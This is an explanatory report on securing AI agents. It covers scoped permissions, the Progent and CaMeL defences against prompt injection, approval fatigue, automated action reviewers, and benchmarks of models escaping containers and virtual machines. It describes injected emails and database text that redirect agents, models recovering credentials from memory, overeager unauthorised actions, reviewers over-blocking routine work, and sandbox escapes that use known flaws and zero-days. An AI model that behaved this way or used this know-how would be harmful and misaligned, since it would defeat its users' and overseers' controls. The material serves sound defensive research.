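The gym's booking service had the same flaw as the compiler. It could cancel any reservation, and it did so without checking the requester's rights. An agent can also become a confused deputy, especially if it works under its user's own login. Suppose a stranger sends an email that persuades the agent to forward a private document. The email service allows this because the user's account has permission to send the document, and the service cannot detect that the stranger prompted the request.

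### From a full login to a narrow permission

A safer gym agent would start with an identity separate from its user's login. The gym could then record the agent's actions separately, and the user could cut the agent off without losing their own access. CoSAI recommends a separate identity for every agent. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own permissions or inherit its user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend. A separate identity adds little safety if the agent still has all the user's permissions.

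The gym could then issue the agent a token, which is data that proves it has certain permissions, such as permission to cancel reservation 4312 within the next ten minutes. Claude Cowork gives each session a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's own. CoSAI recommends creating a new secret for each task and revoking it when the task ends. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. Otherwise, an agent that needed the user's calendar at nine o'clock would still have access at noon, when it opens a stranger's email.

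Giving a token a short lifetime doesn't help much if a thief can use it within seconds. A credential broker avoids the theft by keeping the credential outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside adds it and forwards the request. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, so they never enter the virtual machine. Hiding a credential inside the sandbox protects it much less. CoSAI notes that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview recovered credentials from the memory of running programs.

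A broker protects the key but doesn't restrict how the agent uses it. An agent that can send any request through the broker can still cancel a stranger's reservation, so the operator also needs to limit which operations the agent can perform. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The no-delete mode protects against the loss of whole files, but the agent can still ruin a file's contents by writing to it. For the gym, a read-only mode would let the agent find a class and leave the booking to the user.

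Software outside the model can also check every tool call against a policy before the call runs. Rashidi's survey describes two such systems. The Open Agent Passport reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody had compromised the enforcement software. AgentBound applies Android-style permissions to MCP servers and derives them automatically from each server's source code, so nobody has to write them by hand. These permissions reflect what a server can do, which may be more than a particular user wants it to do at the time.

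The same limits must also apply when an agent delegates work. If the gym agent passes part of its job to a second agent, CoSAI wants the second agent's authority to be equal to or narrower than the first's. If a service cannot represent the narrower permission, the request should fail.

Many of these measures work only if the service enforces them. Restricting a token to one reservation gives no protection if the gym doesn't enforce the restriction. A user whose gym has no such controls can only check the agent's calls before they leave the computer.

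### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system for making those checks. Each of its rules allows or forbids one tool, and can set conditions on the tool's arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Forbid rules take priority over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task.

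In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, and allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the last rule to that recipient. In simplified form, the policy is now:

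```
allow search_emails    if subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails      if number of emails = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg   if recipient = alice
```

One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the agent's attempt and returns an error message. The agent can then post the summary.

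The model has to read untrusted text to update the policy, so an attacker might trick it into adding a harmful rule. Progent therefore adopts a new policy automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. A person or a predefined rule must approve any other change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The tasks involve office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each attack is a prompt injection in a tool's output, and it succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many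 ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

The solver contributed little to these figures. Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every new permission, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When they froze the first policy and allowed no updates, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a careful reviewer approved each policy, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so the reviewer would have few to read.

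The 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that planted text may cause Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver detects any such change, but somebody still has to refuse it. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because booking a hotel is part of the user's task. In the Slack example, a planted instruction could still distort the summary.

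### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Progent's rules cover the content of a call but not where that content came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tracks the origin of every value. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain and extend CaMeL.

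The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the contents of an email or web page. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results.

For example, Nikolaou and colleagues give a plan with three steps:

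1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

A planted message cannot add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads it. But it could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL deals with this by attaching two labels to each value. One records the value's sources, and the other records who may read it. The readers of a private calendar event, for instance, might be the user and the people invited. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to these labels. Two typical policies, in plain words, are:

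```
update_password:  allow only if the new password came from the user
send_email:       allow only if every recipient may read
                  all the private data in the message
```

A policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would keep Bob's message from going to the false address. It would also block the message when nobody is attacking, because the real address comes through the same channel as the false one.

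Nikolaou and colleagues measured this effect by running CaMeL and their own extension of it on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Both systems blocked the same 17 plans, and another 22 tasks failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but the systems might still block them.

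*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found that CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent reduced task completion by up to 7 percentage points.

### Several agents, and later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The database agent and the coordinator treated text from the database as untrusted, but the coordinator included that text in its instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted everything the coordinator sent. An instruction planted in the database could therefore change the messaging agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents has this weakness if at least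 one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and the data keeps its labels when it moves between agents. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. They used none of CaMeL's policies on labels, so these figures show only the effect of separating plans from data. Results also varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark cannot show any benefit for GPT-5.5.

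*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines the labels mathematically, and Peters-Gill and colleagues relay one of its criticisms. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no", then changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined its value. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same gap.

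CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, examines the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take, then checks rules about the order of events, such as one requiring a security agent to get human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the model, which can write a new plan. In a security-office scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can enforce, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often that would matter.

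TACIT, from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), also checks code before it runs. It uses the Scala compiler to track which permissions each piece of code holds. An agent can use all of Scala, whereas CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python.

### Writing the rules

CaMeL's tests on AgentDojo used 28 policies for four simulated workplaces, and a real company has far more tools. Rashidi found that every enforcement system in his survey assumes the policy author is honest, and none handles the author's mistakes.

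Those mistakes are common in the simplest kind of rule, a denylist of forbidden commands. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of them failed to block commands they were meant to block. Progent avoids much of this problem by refusing actions by default, so a forgotten rule stops the agent instead of letting it through.

Using a model to write the rules saves work but introduces errors. Most of Progent's remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded. This suggests that a company should at least decide which tools to trust, even if a model writes the rules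 for each task.

### The gap between checking and acting

A check can be correct when the software makes it but out of date by the time the agent acts, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose the gym agent confirms that reservation 4312 belongs to its user, but the gym reassigns it to someone else before the cancellation arrives. Progent checks each call just before it runs, but its rules cover only the tool and its arguments, so a rule that allows the agent to cancel reservation 4312 would still allow it after the owner had changed.

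CaMeLoT, which checks a whole plan in advance, could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Most of the other six depend on facts that may change during the task, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them when each call is made.

Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves after a user has approved it. The company continually reviews the tools in its own directory, and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to try them on fake data first.

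Short-lived tokens shorten the time between the permission check and the action, but do not eliminate it. The check is safest in the service that performs the action. If the gym verifies who owns a reservation and cancels it in one indivisible step, nothing can change in between.

### Useful work that strict rules block

Most of AgentDojo's tasks suit a fixed plan. To pay a bill, for example, the agent reads the bill and then sends the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this. In some, a website requires the agent to log in first, or a service emails it a code. The agent has to follow these instructions from outsiders to finish the task.

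| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% |

Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time with Progent and never with CaMeL. CaMeL's result means little here because the agent completed no tasks and so had few chances to do harm. Progent can add permissions during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign them correctly among a larger set of tools. Over a long task, these errors accumulated until Progent had blocked nearly everything useful.

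These results are close to a worst case for CaMeL, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly and used older models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two. Better models seem to write plans that cover more of what might happen, but a loss of 13 points is still large for a company that uses agents.

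Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem especially unsuited to a fixed plan, since they cannot predict what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write branches and loops for the situations it predicts. A quarantined model then describes what is on the screen. Planted text on a web page can't add an action to the plan, but it may still affect which branch the agent takes.

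A company could also reserve the strictest rules for the actions that matter most. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes tiers of enforcement based on risk. A gym's agent might then search for classes freely but cancel a reservation only if the reservation number came from the user.

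## Approval prompts and automated reviewers: usage data and experiments

Rules written in advance cannot cover every case, so most coding agents leave some decisions to the user. In Claude Code's manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness displays the proposed action and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. The user can also turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

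An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it and can work out what the action will do.

### What the prompt leaves out

An approval prompt normally shows a command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command whose effect depends on a file in the project. The programmer sees the same prompt whether the command will delete the old build files or the source code and its history.

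*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (a few cases involved both). The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

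### Evidence of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom cannot explain that rate. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some dialogues. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

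Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found similar Python rules among its own staff.

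People also seem to use automatic approval more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Anthropic says experienced users approve automatically about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more while it works. They may be supervising it differently rather than less, although this kind of supervision depends on noticing mistakes in time.

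In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these answers are accurate, people give more attention to requests that look risky, so they may miss dangerous requests that look routine.

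One remedy is to show users fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands could run without approval inside fixed limits. Anthropic did not report whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the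 tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
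|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers double-check the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number blocked by only 6, to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and the classifier seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands.

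Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, though the testers who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click quickly. Even early in a session, testers approved roughly five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

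The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. A tester with none of their own files at stake has less reason to be careful than a developer working on a company's database, but someone who knows they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the study tested attention more than judgement. It provides little evidence about requests where the danger depends on what the user meant.

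The comparison also doesn't measure how often reviewers allow harmless commands, which is half of their job. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that either side blocked in these sessions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It commissioned the study, makes the product that performed best, and published the findings in the announcement that made auto mode the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

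In an independent experiment from the same month, human reviewers did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

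Yan's participants had an easier task than those in Anthropic's study. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved actions the user hadn't requested. They also distinguished between actions, with 88% allowing the agent to phone the airport and 21% allowing it to announce the trip publicly. The 13.6% in Anthropic's study therefore reflects how people perform when a rare danger appears as a technical command among many routine ones, as is usual with coding agents, rather than a fixed human limit.

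In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the participant. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A reviewer that detects every problem may therefore still fail if it leaves the decision to users who tend to approve. A third group, which wrote its own rules in advance, blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%. Most of these rules told the agent to ask, and of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at the prompt.

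### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most approval decisions away from the user. Claude Code first applies ordinary rules, which let the agent read and search files and take other actions the user has specifically allowed. It ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python program. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control lets the programmer inspect and undo those edits. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate call to a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

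Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent compiles a list of branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete them. The classifier handles the command in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking, without any written reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs.
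2. If the filter answers yes, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step. Here it should notice that the request was vague, that the deletion is irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The second stage makes the final decision. If it blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

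The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the tools' outputs, which might contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic accepts that under this design, when the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

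The classifier can't always predict a command's effects either, since these may depend on files it has not read. Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that runs each command in a container with the network turned off, records what changed, and gives a model a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if not. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. On tasks where a harmless-looking command did hidden damage, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results do not measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper needs the network to stay off during the trial run because restoring the earlier state can't retrieve data that has left the machine.

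### What auto mode's error rates can support

In March 2026, Anthropic published auto mode's error rates on three sets of actions. The last column gives the 95% range for the full system's error rate, given each set's sample size.

| Error | Actions tested | Filter alone | Both stages | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 8–30% |
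| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4–7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' real work. The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40, and after most of them the agent only had to try again. It also let more harmful actions through. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which models judging a proposed action held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work, whereas auto mode's second stage shifts the balance towards allowing actions.

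An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help the user but that exceeds what the user authorised. Auto mode missed about 9 of the 52 overeager actions, and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12 to nearly 1 in 3. The result supports the claim that auto mode stops most actions like these, but the sample is too small to show whether it is better or worse than a rival that misses 10%, or whether a new version has improved by a few points.

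The range accounts only for sampling error, and 17% could be too low for two other reasons. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used the same 52 to tune the first stage. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which it describes as a different workload from ordinary use.

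Even a good reviewer may produce mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would, at the published rates, block about 8 of them, miss about 2 and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A user who checked the blocks would find that about five in six were mistakes, and might start overriding them out of habit. Sending the reason for a block back to the agent reduces this risk, because the user never sees most of the blocks.

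Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

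Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial safety improvement for people who previously skipped permission checks and arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed every action carefully. The second group seems small. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and some customers do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

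### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review, its own automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review, and a second agent judges requests to go beyond it.

Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. The main agent found a safer way forward in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The proportions depend on the work and on how strictly the administrator has configured the sandbox.

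| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that no rule allows, except file edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its policy |
| Material the reviewer receives | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
| Point at which it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
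| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The miss rates in the last row do not show that auto-review is better, because one test used real actions and the other used invented ones. OpenAI's reviewer can see tool outputs, which lets it check where a file name or job number came from but also exposes it to planted text. When Anthropic gave its classifier tool outputs, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions.

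The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer at all, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

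OpenAI does not present auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands, and the reviewer does not examine harm that an agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises administrators who see too many routine requests to first adjust the sandbox with narrow exceptions, rather than rely on the reviewer to keep approving them.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

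Both kinds of reviewer compare an action with what the user wants, which is a problem when someone has deceived the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the user had been deceived, and the harmful prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same instructions would also have sent out the credentials.

An approval prompt would have left the decision to the person who had already been fooled. Auto mode, which Anthropic released the following month, normally treats the user's messages as evidence of permission. Anthropic has since instructed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. That rule might have stopped this leak, but only if the classifier had identified the action as a leak, and it sometimes misses simpler cases.

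Fixed limits on files and network access apply regardless of anyone's intentions, so Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. A user who leaves Claude Code's sandbox off has the automated reviewer but not those limits.

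## Controlled tests of whether models can break out of a sandbox

A sandbox protects the user only if the agent stays inside it. Researchers have tested whether models can escape when told to, which shows what an attacker might achieve after taking control of an agent through prompt injection. They have also tested whether models escape without being asked, which is a risk even without an attacker.

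### Escaping on instruction

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March 2026. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent works at a command line inside a container and tries to read a secret phrase stored outside it. Every task has a deliberate weakness, which is in the software that manages groups of containers in four tasks, in the container engine or its settings in eight, and in the kernel in six. The agent learns from the prompt that it is in a container and has permission to escape, but not what the weakness is.

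Each container runs inside a virtual machine, which holds the secret phrase outside the container. An agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine and cannot reach the computer that runs the test. The virtual machine has its own kernel, so the researchers could install an old one with known flaws without exposing their own systems. Scoring is also simple, because an agent should be able to submit the right phrase only if it escaped.

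During development, models found four ways to reach the phrase that the researchers had not planned. Two used the virtual machine's default login details, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The researchers replaced the login details, closed off the extra kernel flaws and read the records of successful attempts to look for other shortcuts.

Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five attempts at each task. A security specialist had rated the tasks by how long an expert would need, and two others checked the ratings. The best models did very well on the easy tasks and failed completely on the hardest:

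| Difficulty (1 to 5) | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Under 30 minutes | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0% |

Overall, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The easy tasks matter most to ordinary users because they involve careless settings that developers often leave in place, such as the privileged mode Daytona uses.

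AISI reported that every successful escape used a publicly known weakness. Careful configuration and timely updates would therefore have stopped all of them. But each task contained a known weakness by design, so the models didn't need to look for new ones, and the result doesn't show whether they could have found any.

Success also depended on the computing budget, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Up to the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, each tenfold increase raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount, so a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Many attempts cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford a great many.

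In a separate experiment, the researchers told the two best models which weakness to look for. Both escaped much sooner on small token budgets, which suggests that finding the weakness had been the main obstacle there. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

A low score can also mean that a model was unwilling to try. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness could also explain the result, since their records show that GPT-5.2 used language resembling a refusal in about 46% of its attempts and stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures. An attacker who persuaded it not to refuse might get a higher success rate.

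### Stronger models and an ordinary virtual machine

These results were soon out of date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and in AISI's tests it escaped at least once in every task, including the hardest. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had escaped in about half of its attempts. The new tests allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the old limit. The higher limit alone does not explain the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and failed 30 to 32 times each, while Mythos Preview failed 14 times.

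In all 14 of those failures, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model's attack crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut off the agent's access. The benchmark can now distinguish Mythos Preview from a more capable model only by how often each one crashes the sandbox.

Mythos Preview also escaped from a sandbox in one of Anthropic's tests. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (2026), a researcher had instructed it to get out and learned from an unexpected email that it had succeeded. The card's footnotes explain that the sandbox was on a separate computer from the one running the model. Mythos Preview did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. It would need its weights to operate independently of the company.

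Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a container alone and recommends running it inside at least a virtual machine. In August 2026, a tester at the security company Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine on a Linux computer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes, although the first crashed the computer before the escape was complete. The tester updated the software after each one, and by the third, the virtual machine software was the latest version. The agent still got out, partly by using zero-days it had found itself, for which no fixes existed.

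Trail of Bits blames the size of the attack surface. An ordinary virtual machine offers many features that an agent doesn't need, and even a harmless feature such as a display adds code that may contain flaws. The agent also tried to escape from Firecracker, which supports far fewer devices. The agent crashed the computer but did not escape, though Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time. The company recommends small, security-focused virtual machines, rapid updates, close monitoring and a limit on how long an agent can run.

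The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted these findings in September in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and wrote of virtual machines, "It won't work". That is too broad, given the result with Firecracker. The test also involved just one person using one computer, who had to restart it whenever the agent crashed it. Repeated crashes on a company's servers would probably have alerted someone. Even so, one success is enough to show that an ordinary virtual machine can fail to contain a capable agent.

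### Leaving the sandbox unasked

An agent that can escape its sandbox may never try to. Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure how often Claude models try to escape without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) introduced the test in November. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside. A French news report, Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, describes 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The weaknesses are easy to find, so the results depend much more on what the model chooses to do than on its skill.

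An agent might be given a maintenance job that it lacks the access to finish, while a password that would help is outside the sandbox. The agent may be told that the job is urgent or that it should search everywhere, but it is never authorised to leave the sandbox. An honest agent can always stop and report that it lacks access.

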